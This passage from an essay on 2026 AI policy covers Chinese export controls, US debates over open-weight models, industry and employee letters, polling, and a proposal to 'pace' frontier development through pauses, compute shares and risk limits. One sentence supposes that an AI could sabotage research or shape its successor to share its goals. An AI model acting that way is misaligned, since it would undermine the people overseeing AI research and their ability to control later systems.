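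On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to companies that install a restricted model abroad, but not to those that serve foreign customers over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign users could keep using the best Chinese models but might no longer get their own copies. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal.

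If China adopts strict controls, fewer people will be able to obtain the newest weights, as supporters of nonproliferation want. But other governments would also learn that neither superpower is a dependable source of AI they can run themselves. They could respond by training their own models or by pooling their compute with other countries. Guaranteed access might prevent this, just as security guarantees persuaded some countries to give up nuclear weapons, but some governments won't trust a promise from a country that has already cut off its customers.

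### Companies, employees and voters

In the United States, technology companies have lobbied hard against restricting open models. In late July 2026, as officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a group of technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It argues that open-source software already supports most of the internet and important military systems, and that open models could give American engineers a similar foundation. Nvidia also opposed a ban. Both companies would benefit from wide use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips they run on and Microsoft rents out computing power.

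Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its own business. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. That position is compatible with restricting open-weight models that have dangerous capabilities, which would still favour a company that keeps its weights private.

The administration pursued several approaches at once. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models would exempt open ones. Later that month, the administration was still considering the ban on Chinese open models, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). Officials had also drafted an order for an industry body that would supervise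 leading AI companies, but work on it stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for safety on its own. Attackers could still download the weights, as could developers elsewhere. The ban would mainly protect American companies from competition and from possible hidden flaws in foreign software.

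Employees of AI companies have pushed for more restraint than their employers have accepted. Over 1,000 people working at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in late July. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. Many of the signatories probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, which makes their concern more credible. But they asked only for the means to slow development, and they may well disagree about when to use them.

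Surveys suggest that the American public supports caution. In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. A survey that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that 64 per cent wanted developers not to build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or not to build it at all.

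Neither survey asked how many companies should be allowed to build advanced AI. Someone who wants stricter safety rules may also object to three or four companies controlling the technology, or may change their mind if a limit makes AI services more expensive. Both surveys also came before the events of 2026. Public support for caution gives politicians some protection if they slow the industry down, but it doesn't show that voters would back a closed list of developers.

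### Slowing the leaders instead of reducing their number

A government could slow down all developers instead of limiting how many there are. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain level of ability may appear. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the source of the racing scenario in Gan's model, and mainly want to reduce the risk of human extinction. They describe four options, with tentative numbers.

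| Option | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including unreleased ones, for example by using all their compute to serve customers |
| Shares of compute | Use at least 70 per cent of compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish |
| Older models for AI research | Automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
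| Risk limit | Keep the danger below a maximum set by the government, as judged by independent assessors |

They would start with the pause, because it is the simplest to enforce. The government would then choose the shares of compute or the rule on older models, and eventually move to the risk limit. They think the US government could begin with almost no preparation. That may be true of the technical work, but no existing law clearly authorises the government to stop American companies from training models.

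Under the second option, a company would have only 5 per cent of its compute left for everything else, including training new models. A company with a million H100s would have 50,000 left, and a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 18 months on those, compared with 27 days on all million. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take only two months, so the company could still make progress with efficient methods. The government would measure models' abilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast.

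Auditors would check that a company published nearly all the code and results from projects using the 25 per cent share of compute, so they wouldn't need to decide whether each project was really about safety. Having to publish would discourage the company from using that compute to get ahead of its rivals. But foreign developers could read the results too, including any that happened to make AI more capable.

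The rule on older models is meant to slow the cycle in which each AI system helps to build the next. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. But if China had no such rule, its researchers could use their newest models, which by some measures are only about three months behind the best American ones. They might then have better research tools than the Americans, whose tools would be nine months old.

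Lifland and colleagues prefer a limit on risk to the other options, because it would let a company advance quickly when it had strong evidence that doing so was safe. Their example is a maximum of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, which adds up to 11 per cent over a year. If four companies were at the maximum and their risks were independent, the total for the year would be 38 per cent. To hold the total at about 1 per cent a month, a regulator would have to limit each of the four to a quarter of a per cent. The number of developers therefore still matters under a risk limit, unless the regulator sets one maximum for the whole industry and divides it between them.

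A law that slows every company may be harder to get through Congress than one that keeps newcomers out. A pause would immediately cost existing companies money, and they have lobbyists to oppose it, whereas many of the newcomers that a licence would exclude don't exist yet. On the other hand, a common slowdown doesn't require officials to decide which companies may compete, and each company could accept it knowing that its American rivals had to slow down too.

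The usual objection to a limit is that China would take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms and weights to steal. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI alone, points out that the fear of China overtaking is also the basis of the case for waiting for a global agreement.

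How soon China might overtake the United States depends on how much it relies on American progress and how far behind it is. The table assumes that both countries have been advancing at the same speed and that the United States then halves its speed. It shows how long China would take to catch up, depending on how much of its progress came from copying American work. The three-month gap is roughly that of the best open-weight model. The two-year gap is an estimate that Cheung and Wang attribute to leading Chinese AI founders, who blame a shortage of compute.

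| Part of Chinese progress that comes from copying | Three months behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 4 years |
| Half | 1 year | 8 years |
| All | Never | Never |

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying, and that share could fall if its companies had to rely on their own research. A slowdown of a few months looks fairly safe for the United States in most cases, but one lasting several years is much riskier without China's agreement.

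Slowing the leading developers would also let more of the others catch up. Those now a year behind could reach the frontier during a long slowdown, and the rules would have to cover each of them, including some in countries that hadn't adopted any. Lifland and colleagues want American pacing to become international as early as possible. The longer the United States waited to seek an agreement, the more governments and companies it would need to persuade.
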